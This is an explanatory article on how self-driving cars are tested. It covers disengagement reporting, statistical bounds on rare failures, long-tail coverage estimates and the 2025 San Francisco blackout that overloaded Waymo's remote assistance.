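Developers can't scatter debris on a public street or switch off a city's signals, so on public roads they have to look for these conditions. Construction permits and closure notices show where crews will be working, and a developer can send cars past those sites by day and at night. Driving past one closure a dozen times in a morning is less informative than driving past a dozen different closures, because the cones are the same each time. Crews sometimes switch a signal off for maintenance, but blackouts come without warning, which is a good reason to stage dead signals on a track.

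The backup driver watches the road and takes over if, for example, the car heads for a coned-off lane. California has required these drivers to complete training and to have three years' driving experience, no more than one point on their licence and no drink-driving offence in the past ten years. Some companies use a crew of two. Brad Templeton's *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018) describes one person who watches the road constantly and a second who monitors the software, looks up fairly often and can cover for the driver for a few seconds.

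A disengagement is a switch out of self-driving mode because the technology has failed or the backup driver must take control immediately for safety. The car normally records what its sensors detected and what the software planned. A crew member can add a note on the reason, such as "late merge, old lane lines visible". Engineers use the recording to work out whether the software missed traffic cones, misread the row they formed or chose a bad path. They then turn the event into a scenario and run each new version of the software on it.

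### California's nine million test miles

Companies with testing permits drove more than nine million miles on California's public roads between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that 4.192 million of those miles, nearly half, were driverless. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take over early, so a disengagement rate calculated over all nine million miles would mix two different kinds of event.

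The reports also leave out testing in simulation, on private tracks and in other states, as well as driving under a deployment permit, which lets a company run a commercial service. The California DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

Companies choose where they test, and this affects their disengagement rates. Peng cites a 2018 General Motors report that found that situations such as left turns and lanes blocked by construction could be up to 40 times as frequent per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Suppose two companies run identical software that needs a takeover at one work zone in 50. If one company meets a work zone every 10 miles and the other every 400, the first will report a disengagement every 500 miles and the second every 20,000. Their rates would be equal if they reported disengagements per work zone instead of per mile.

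Companies also influence when a takeover happens and whether it counts. One may tell its drivers to take over whenever they see a flagger, while another tells them to wait until a collision looks likely. The rule counts takeovers that safe operation "requires", which leaves room for judgement. Templeton cites one intervention every 13 miles, reportedly at Uber, and one every 80,000 miles, once reported by Google's project, now Waymo. These figures don't show that Google's software was 6,000 times better than Uber's.

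Even an honest count of disengagements does not show what the car would have done without the driver. If the driver takes control 100 metres before a row of cones, the car might have merged safely at 60 metres or driven straight into the work area, but either case counts as one disengagement.

### Estimating what the car would have done

To find out, developers can simulate the rest of the drive. They start with the recorded positions and speeds at the moment of the takeover and let the same version of the software carry on without the driver. They repeat the run many times with small changes in what the sensors detect and how nearby drivers react. If the simulated car enters the closed lane in 10 of 100 runs, the takeover has a failure probability of 0.1. The expected number of failures is the sum over all takeovers:

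expected failures = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Suppose a developer records 200 takeovers in 6,000 passages through work zones. In 150 of them, the simulated car always merges in time. In 40, it has a 10 per cent chance of entering the closed lane, and in the other 10 the chance is 80 per cent. That gives 4 + 8 = 12 expected failures, or one per 500 passages. Counting every takeover as a failure would give one per 30 passages, a rate nearly 17 times as high. The developer must then add any real failures that the driver didn't prevent to the 12 expected ones.

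The earlier the backup driver takes over, the more the developer has to rely on the simulator to judge whether the takeover was necessary. At 35 miles an hour, a takeover 30 metres before the cones leaves about two seconds to simulate, and one at 150 metres leaves almost ten. In that longer simulation, a driver in the next lane might make room when a real one wouldn't. If the simulated cones are also too easy to detect, the developer will wrongly dismiss some takeovers as unnecessary. Engineers can check the simulator's results by rebuilding a few of the closures on a track and letting the car continue past the point where the backup driver took over.

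### What California will count instead

California's April 2026 rules end disengagement reports. Companies will instead report miles driven, certain system failures, hard braking during testing, and each "immobilization", when a driverless car stops in a live lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. For each immobilization, they must report how long the stop lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars stopped at the same time, which is useful for studying blackouts.

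A hard-braking report is required when a car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour brakes at over 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 miles an hour. The company has to state what kind of object the car detected, so a regulator could identify cases of braking for debris.

The new measures seem better suited to border conditions, but they may miss an important event. Suppose all the equipment works, but the software misreads a row of cones and the backup driver calmly steers away. The rules require a report when a driver takes over because of a system failure, defined as a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. It is unclear whether misreading the cones counts. If it doesn't, a company's backup drivers could correct the same mistake every day without the company reporting it.

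### When the backup driver's attention lapses

The safety of supervised testing depends on both the car and the backup driver. If a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one in 100, an error goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. If developers improve the car so that it makes a dangerous error only every 10,000 miles, the driver has much less to do and may start to daydream. If the driver then misses one error in five, an error goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles, which makes the test twice as dangerous even though the car makes a tenth as many errors.

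Templeton calls this possibility a "valley of danger", in which a car drives well enough to make its driver complacent but not well enough to drive alone. He argues that the car's errors should be reasonably independent of the driver's, and that drivers may pay more attention in complicated places. That is plausible at a brightly lit work zone full of trucks, but less so for a dark object on an unlit road, which both the camera and the driver may fail to see.

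The most serious failure of this kind came on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Peng's summary of preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, the sensors detected her six seconds before impact, but the software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. It determined that braking was needed only 1.3 seconds before impact, and the car's automatic emergency braking was off. This left braking to the backup driver, who had been watching videos on a phone a few seconds earlier.

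Templeton recommends gaze monitoring and two-person crews. Both should help, but even an attentive driver may have very little time to react. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. Peng gives an average human reaction time of about 1.3 seconds, so about half of that time would have passed before a driver began to steer.

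### Injuries to test drivers

Supervised testing can also injure the backup driver. Test drivers for Waymo and Amazon's Zoox suffered at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, as Richman (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. The figures come from federal workplace-safety data that the news site TechCrunch obtained. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. After a car in Phoenix braked without explanation, its test driver could not work for more than 150 days. A fast-turning steering wheel caught another driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack.

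Sudden braking was the most common cause, often in response to debris that wasn't there, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Zoox drivers said their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026. Making an obstacle detector sensitive enough to find a real ladder also makes it produce false alarms like these.

The injury data are incomplete because employers have to report only some cases, and they can't be used to calculate an injury rate without the number of supervised miles. They also include injuries from braking that may have been right. One Waymo car stopped so hard for children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work. Companies should publish injuries per million supervised miles and separate those caused by braking for real hazards from those caused by braking when there was no hazard.

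## Why test miles cannot cover the long tail

Developers cannot rely on test miles to find every rare road condition. A fleet needs to drive hundreds of millions of miles just to show that its cars are safe on average, and even that distance gives only weak evidence about how they handle any one rare condition.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that a car fails in any given mile. If the miles are independent, the probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is the solution to:

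(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So at 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 miles without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the car fails less than once per 1,000 miles. Medical researchers use the same calculation when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect.

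*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this bound to road deaths. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its cars did no worse, a developer would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate near the 2013 figure to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

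*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of billions of miles, from RAND and others, rely on a bell curve that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula above. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out that counting what developers already know about a car before it reaches the road could reduce the miles needed. That is reasonable, but knowledge about the design helps least with road conditions that the designers didn't think of.

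### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a backup driver in February 2023. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million such miles in five metropolitan areas, according to Waymo's September update. Kalra and Paddock had called it impossible to drive this far before releasing the cars to the public. Waymo drove most of those miles after release, too late to inform its decision to remove the backup driver. The bound also assumes that the car stays the same, but Waymo has changed its software during that time.

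A car can have a low average death rate and still be dangerous in rare conditions. If flooded roads made up one mile in a million, and a car were 1,000 times as likely to kill someone there as elsewhere, flooded roads would raise its overall death rate by only 0.1 per cent, which is far too small a difference to detect.

To learn how a car handles one condition, a tester has to count encounters with it instead of miles. It takes about 300 encounters without a failure to show that a car fails at fewer than 1 per cent of work zones with a particular layout. If the layout turns up once in 100,000 passages through road works, a fleet that makes 10,000 passages a day would need 3,000 days, or more than eight years. A track crew could stage 300 runs in under three weeks, but only for a layout that somebody had already thought of.

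### Koopman's two worlds

How much developers learn from a long test drive depends on how many kinds of dangerous situation there are. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles on average, and the developer tests it for a billion miles.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
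| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises of any kind | 1 million | 1 million |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

If a kind of surprise occurs once every m miles on average, the probability of seeing it at least once in n miles is:

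1 − e^(−n/m)

With 100 kinds of surprise, n/m is 10 and the probability of seeing a given kind at least once is 99.995 per cent. The developer sees each kind about ten times and can repair them all. With 100,000 kinds, n/m is 0.01 and the probability is just under 1 per cent. The developer sees and repairs about 995 kinds, but the remaining 99,000 or so together still cause a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

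After a billion miles, the zero-failure bound gives the developer 95 per cent confidence that any particular unseen kind of surprise occurs less than once per 333 million miles. But the bound applies to each of the remaining 99,000 kinds separately, and their combined rate is still high. To halve the original rate of surprises, the fleet would have to drive about 69 billion miles, which would take about 330 years at four million miles a week.

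Real roads probably have both common and rare surprises. If half of all surprises came from each of Koopman's worlds, a billion miles of testing and repair would double the interval between surprises to about 2.02 million miles. A second billion would increase it only to 2.04 million. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman warns that developers who drive until something fails and then fix it could reach such a ceiling before their cars are acceptably safe.

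Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and his 2018 slides put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", the statistical term for his second world. He has since become more confident, writing in a 2026 essay that edge cases are infinite for practical purposes and that the industry has already admitted defeat by relying on remote assistants. But that reliance is weak evidence that edge cases are infinite, because a company would also want remote assistants if there were only 100 kinds of surprise and it hadn't yet fixed them all.

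A better reason to expect a heavy tail is the number of ways ordinary things can combine. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) traces the difficulty to the rarity of dangerous events together with the huge number of things that can vary on a road. In the earlier example, eight features of a single lane closure gave 11,664 combinations, but most of these may be harmless, so the count doesn't show how many would make a car fail.

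In 2026, Waymo's cars had trouble with flooded roads and freeway work zones after the fleet had driven well over 100 million miles. This shows that serious problems can remain after a lot of driving, but it doesn't settle the question either, because floods and lane closures aren't unusual.

### Estimating what is still unseen

A developer can get some idea of how much of the long tail a fleet has encountered by counting how often situations repeat. The fleet has probably encountered most situations if the same ones keep coming up, but many are probably still unseen if nearly every one is new.

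The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns this into a number. Let n be the number of encounters so far and f₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once. The probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about:

f₁ / n

To see why, we can pick a recorded encounter at random and treat it as the last one. It would have been new if its kind appears nowhere else in the record, which is true of f₁ of the n encounters.

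Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 encounters with road works, and 120 kinds appear only once. The estimated share of encounters that involve kinds the fleet has not yet seen is 120 / 10,000, or 1.2 per cent. *STADS* (2018), which applies the same reasoning to software bugs, uses the inverse of this share to estimate how long the next discovery will take. In this example, the fleet would need about 83 more encounters (1 / 0.012) on average to find a new kind.

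The estimate could distinguish Koopman's two worlds well before a billion miles. After 100 million miles, a fleet in either world would have met about 100 surprises. About 37 of them would be the only one of their kind so far if there were 100 kinds of surprise, compared with nearly all 100 if there were 100,000 kinds. The developer would have to keep recording a situation after fixing the software to handle it, or repeats would be missing from the count.

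A company could therefore publish useful evidence about the long tail without revealing its software, but it would also have to publish its definition of a "kind", because that choice can completely change the measured coverage. According to *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024), a developer who uses only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, can easily reach full coverage. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), 113,767 segments of simulated driving covered 97 per cent of the classes in one coarse scheme but left 3,702 classes unseen in the full one.

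*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. When the researchers subdivided 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, they got 78 categories, and a larger share of the data fell into categories with few examples.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating a failure as new if the existing fixes wouldn't prevent it, which would be a sensible definition for self-driving cars. By this definition, a failure at a closure with blue cones isn't a new kind if the fix for orange cones also works for blue. Failures at two closures that look alike count as different kinds if they need different fixes.

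Labelling errors can also distort the estimate. If 50 of the 120 kinds seen once were mislabelled familiar closures, correcting the labels would lower the estimated unseen share from 1.2 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) warns that rules for when to stop sampling can fail when the data contain false rare kinds like these.

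Li and colleagues also show that developers can't know in advance how many tests will be enough without assuming something about the tail, because it could be heavy enough to leave nearly everything dangerous unseen. Developers therefore have to decide from the results whether to continue, but if they check repeatedly and stop at the first good number, they will tend to stop too early. To address this, Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the unseen share that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tried it on records of AI coding assistants, so it still needs a trial on driving data.

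In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) add an imaginary category with a chosen probability to the known ones and calculate how many recorded scenarios it would take to see them all. The result depends heavily on the chosen probability. Finding the imaginary category alone, at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 30,000 scenarios if it makes up one scenario in 10,000, and three million if it makes up one in a million.

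The estimated share also leaves out severity. An unseen 1.2 per cent could be entirely harmless or could include an open trench. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that the decision to stop testing should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept. It also considers testing alone unable to show the extreme reliability that self-driving cars need.

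### A larger fleet and a new city

A larger fleet encounters rare conditions more often per week, but no more often per mile. In March, Waymo (2026) reported driving over four million miles a week. At that rate, a fleet would encounter a condition that occurs once per 100 million miles about every 25 weeks, and a fleet ten times as large would encounter it every two or three weeks. Squair (2018) drew on Koopman's argument to warn that a tenfold increase in cars would make very rare events visible, in a message to a system-safety mailing list titled *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*.

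If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, driving more miles each week helps the developer find and fix them sooner. But if there are 100,000, driving ten times as many miles turns four surprises a week into 40, nearly all of them new. Fixing them makes the car only slightly safer per mile, while more people are exposed to failures.

The Good-Turing estimate applies only to further encounters like those already sampled, so it may not hold in a new city, where the roads may have conditions that never occur in the home city. Suppose the unseen share is 1.2 per cent at home, but 10 per cent of the road works in the new city are of kinds that don't exist at home. If the other 90 per cent resemble those at home, the unseen share in the new city is about 11 per cent.

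Miles driven in earlier conditions can still provide some evidence of safety in new ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city, assuming 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the researchers could be at least 84.4 per cent confident that the car failed in no more than one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raised this figure to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would have.

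Even this modest credit requires good reason to think the new conditions are no worse. That would be hard to argue for a move from city streets to freeways, where cars approach a taper faster and have fewer safe places to stop. Waymo's public comparisons with human drivers cover surface streets, so they provide little evidence about freeway work zones.

### Does the car need to have met it before?

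People can steer around a sofa in the road without having seen one there before, and driving software may also be able to generalise. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case isn't necessarily difficult, even if it never came up during development. If a car handles most new situations correctly, the number of kinds of situation it hasn't seen matters much less.

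Koopman's calculation already allows for some of this, because his 100,000 kinds of surprise include only unsafe ones, not situations that the car handles correctly the first time. But it also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind, which may be too pessimistic. If each repair fixed a group of 50 related kinds, a billion test miles would raise the interval between surprises from one million miles to about 1.65 million. If each repair fixed 1,000, the second world would behave like the first. The number of kinds that each repair fixes therefore seems more important than the total number of kinds.

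In July 2026, Waymo described its system as "confidently navigating new cities" as it prepared to start driverless operation in four more. Its expansion suggests that much of what the software learns in one city works in another, but the announcement included no results for unfamiliar work zones. Waymo also claims its world model can simulate events its cars have never recorded, though driving through a strange event correctly is harder than simulating it.

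Waymo built that world model on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, accepts that such models may help developers cover more of the long tail, but doubts that they will make cars acceptably safe on their own any time soon.

General models and research planners did poorly in the work-zone tests described earlier, which mostly supports his caution. Commercial systems may generalise better, but their developers haven't published comparable scores.

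A fix may also fail to carry over to the next case of the same kind. Koopman's 2026 essay cites a school district that tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. School buses are common, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, which can make it hard to work out which training data would correct a fault, but he presents this as speculation.

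A car could also stay safe in a new situation it couldn't interpret, if it detected its own uncertainty and slowed down in time. Koopman describes seeing a person beside the road and a dog in the middle of it. He slowed down because something looked odd, then realised that the dog was straining against a leash he couldn't see. He didn't need to have seen that situation before to avoid driving into the leash.

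If a car recognised 90 per cent of surprises in time and responded safely, it would go ten million miles between dangerous ones instead of one million. At 99 per cent, it would go 100 million. In the scenario with 100,000 kinds of surprise, this ability would help far more than a billion miles of testing and repair.

Machine learning is over-confident, which makes it difficult for self-driving cars to detect unfamiliar situations. Koopman ranks doing this reliably as the first of five challenges for robotaxis. He gives the example of freshly poured concrete, which cars from two robotaxi companies have driven into. The construction markings were too unlike the training data to keep the cars out, and the cars evidently didn't detect the mismatch in time.

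Developers can test whether a car recognises unfamiliar situations by keeping some kinds of road works out of the training data and checking whether the car slows or asks for help when it meets them. If it detected all of about 300 different unfamiliar situations, the zero-failure bound would support a detection rate of at least 99 per cent. Developers can finish a test of that size, unlike a 69-billion-mile drive. The rate could be lower for real surprises, because the test situations would still come from what people had recorded or imagined.

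The test also needs plenty of ordinary road works, or software that always requests help would get a perfect score. If cars requested help unnecessarily at one in 100 of them, a fleet driving through road works 10,000 times a day would send 100 needless requests. Remote assistants could probably answer these if they were spread over the day, but a power cut could make hundreds of cars request help at the same moment.

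## Testing remote assistance and the whole fleet: the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco while hundreds of Waymo cars were operating there. The cars could handle dead signals, and by Waymo's count they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But they still blocked intersections, buses and an ambulance, largely because so many cars sent confirmation requests that the remote assistants fell behind. A single car would probably have passed a track test at one dead signal with an assistant ready to answer.

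### From noon to eight in the evening

Waymo (2026) gave its timeline on 30 January in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that authorises paid robotaxi rides. Some traffic signals were dark by noon. The cars treated them as four-way stops and, according to the company, had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.

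The overload that Waymo describes can't explain every stopped car, because one was blocking traffic more than two hours before it. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments, says firefighters found the Waymo car when they reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move it to make room for other crews.

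At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, and some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. Waymo had set up these checks as a precaution in its early days, when it had far fewer cars, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

At 5:14 p.m., the city dispatched an ambulance to an address near 7th and Natoma Streets, but a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. Staff phoned Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew heading for a burning building near Grant Avenue, an area the city had already told robotaxi companies to avoid in two messages. A dispatcher who phoned about the car was still on hold at 5:53.

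Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., almost an hour after the surge began. Mayor Daniel Lurie had asked the company's chief executive during the outage to take the cars off the streets, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. But the city received most of its reports of stopped cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. When service is suspended, each car still has to find somewhere to park or drive back to a depot, possibly through more dark intersections. Service resumed on Sunday evening (Fortune, 2025).

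Between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes and averaged about five minutes each. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo had had some warning of this on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the same hotline, totaling 38 minutes, and the problem was dealt with only after the mayor sent a text message.

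### Counting stops and cars

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some accounts confuse stops with cars. The official summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refer to more than 1,500 robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were there.

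The state counts a stop only if the car can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo says its total may also include cars held up by ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the rate would have been about 23 stops per 100 dark signals crossed. A tester who scored each crossing separately would have found that most went reasonably well.

More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The Transportation Authority counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car manually. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two, while SFMTA found at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars. These differences are small. It matters more that a two-minute stop and a 40-minute stop are counted the same, and that Waymo has not disclosed how long the stops lasted.

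Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that at a state conference in January, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled or to give a timeline, citing trade secrets. A judge reprimanded Waymo for this, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The company released the count three weeks after the conference.

On 2 March 2026, a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout. Waymo apologised, but its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond. They also did not say how many extra staff it had hired to handle surges. In November, Hatlestad (2026) wrote in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo was still redacting the length of stoppages from its reports to the state.

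### How a small excess becomes a long wait

A simple queue shows how remote assistance can fail suddenly. The numbers here are illustrative. If 50 assistants take 30 seconds over each request, they can clear 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, cars get their answers promptly. If a power cut raises the rate to 120, the backlog grows by 20 a minute:

backlog = (a − c) × t

wait = backlog / c

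Here a is the number of requests arriving each minute, c the number the assistants can clear each minute and t the time in minutes. After half an hour with demand only 20 per cent above capacity, the backlog is 600 and a new request has to wait six minutes, up from seconds. If demand then drops back to 90 a minute, the assistants reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute and need an hour to clear it.

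This calculation works for a fleet of thousands. In a smaller fleet, the queue eventually stops growing because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. Suppose each car drives for five minutes between requests, and the same 50 assistants are on duty.

| Cars in the blackout | Cars standing still at any moment | Time until an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | About 36 | 30 seconds |
| 800 | 300 | 3 minutes |
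| 1,600 | 1,100 | 11 minutes |

Once all the assistants are busy, the wait for an answer is N / c − 5 minutes, where N is the number of cars. Doubling the fleet from 800 to 1,600 therefore makes the wait almost four times as long. A company that handled a small outage well could fail badly in a similar one a year later, with the same software but more cars. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages.

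The real overload was probably more complicated. If half of the 7,000 crossings had happened within one hour and each had needed an answer, the assistants would have received about 58 requests a minute. Seventy assistants, the number Waymo gave in early 2026, could have kept up as long as each request took less than 72 seconds. So either the requests took longer than that, the cars sent more than one request per crossing, many assistants were busy elsewhere or not on duty, or Waymo managed the queue badly. Waymo's account of the evening doesn't include the figures needed to tell which of these happened.

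In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written just after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith suspected that Waymo had managed its queue of assistance requests poorly. He has seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry, and notes that they can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also considered whether the cars had rejected the assistants' advice, and presents both ideas as speculation.

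### Why a test of one car misses this

The queue forms because the cars need help at the same time. Suppose a tester finds that a car needs help 2 per cent of the time. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that get into difficulty independently, about 20 need help at any moment, and the number will almost never go above 40. The average would also be 2 per cent if no car needed help on 49 days out of 50 and all 1,000 needed it on the fiftieth. A test of one car measures only this average, so it can't distinguish between the two fleets.

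Human drivers also get confused in a blackout, but they don't all react in the same way. Robotaxis that run the same software can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Koopman told Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that if 98 per cent of 1,000 cars handle a situation correctly, 20 cars are still in trouble, and a city in an emergency may need the streets they block.

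Robotaxis can also block one another, as Smith noticed in images of the blackout. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, has said they travel in a long line, and when the first one can't handle a situation, the ones behind it stop too. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may spend time on the fourth car in the line, even though it can't move until the first one does.

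### Load tests of remote assistance

A developer can test its remote assistants without putting cars on the road. Engineers would prepare several hundred recordings or simulations of cars at intersections with dead traffic signals and send them to assistants on a normal shift, first at the usual rate and then at two, five and ten times that rate. They would record how long the slowest 1 per cent of requests took, because the average can look acceptable even when a few cars block an intersection for half an hour.

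The test should also measure wrong answers. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it had detected a school bus with active signals. The assistant said no, and the car illegally passed the stopped bus. Nothing suggests that this assistant was overloaded, but assistants with a long queue of requests may well make more such mistakes. Testers could mix in recordings of a working red light behind a lorry and count how often an assistant tells the car to go.

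Testers also need to check which requests the remote assistants answer first. A car that is blocking an ambulance should go ahead of one waiting at an empty corner, but the system can do this only if it has information about the ambulance. The same test should therefore include the hotline for first responders, with callers reporting blocked streets while many requests are coming in.

City staff could test the hotline even more cheaply by phoning it at random hours. A 2024 state law gave companies until July 2026 to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. If 60 calls in a row met that limit, the city could be 95 per cent confident, by the zero-failure bound, that fewer than about one call in 20 takes too long. But response times on quiet days are a poor guide to those in a blackout, so staff should make some of the calls during a load test.

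### Losing the network or the central system

Remote assistance also depends on a working connection. The surge in requests on 20 December implies that many cars could still reach Waymo, but a longer power cut or an earthquake could disable the mobile network too. Koopman says in his slides that a car has to stay safe even when communications fail.

On a closed course, engineers can cut the car's link to remote assistance just before it reaches a dead signal. The car should then cross by itself or stop outside the traffic lanes, and it should fail the test if it waits in the intersection for a reply. They could then repeat the test in simulation with every car in a district offline, since twenty cars trying to stop along the same stretch of kerb will not all fit.

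A fault in an operator's own systems can stop a fleet on ordinary roads with working signals. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road in Wuhan, China, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). When the trouble began at 8:57 p.m., the city had more than 1,000 of these cars, Caixin Global (2026) reported. Some of the stopped cars were in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries.

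Passengers in Wuhan had as much trouble reaching the company as San Francisco's dispatchers did. The Republic reported that a screen in one car showed that help would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a man who spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road while lorries sped past and the in-car phone line repeatedly cut him off.

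The police blamed a "system failure" without saying which system had failed, so it isn't certain that a central fault was the cause. Tests with cones or dead signals would not have revealed such a fault. A developer can look for one by shutting down servers, map updates or the dispatch system while a small group of cars drives on a track. The cars should leave the traffic lanes before they stop. Baidu's cars evidently stayed in their lanes, and a stop in the middle lane of a ring road is a poor minimal risk condition.

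### Staging a regional outage

A developer can't switch off a third of a city's traffic signals for a test, but can simulate the outage. The simulation would need several hundred simulated cars running the real driving software on the same streets, with real remote assistants answering their requests. If each car were simulated alone, as is common in tests of driving software, the cars could not block one another or compete for an assistant.

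The simulation should also include power cuts at the company's own facilities, which Waymo had on 20 December. In a longer outage, cars that can't recharge will eventually stop wherever they are, so the developer should run the simulation until every car is parked and measure how long that takes. Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m. and reports kept coming in until 8, so withdrawing the fleet may have been one of the hardest parts of the evening.

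Engineers could check parts of the simulation on a track with 20 cars and a few intersections with dead traffic signals. This wouldn't reproduce a backlog of hundreds of requests, but requests would still queue if only one or two assistants were on duty. They could then see whether the cars at the back of a line leave room for the one in front to turn round.

### Outage notices and other changes

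Waymo has since changed its software and operations. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert so staff can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out for the whole fleet. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the supervisors that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

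The notice makes sense because a signal with no visible light is much more likely to be dead during a power cut. It is also more practical than hiring more assistants. In the queue example, a fleet of 1,600 cars would need nearly 150 assistants to answer every request without a backlog. If the notice let cars cross three out of four dark signals without asking, the original 50 would be enough.

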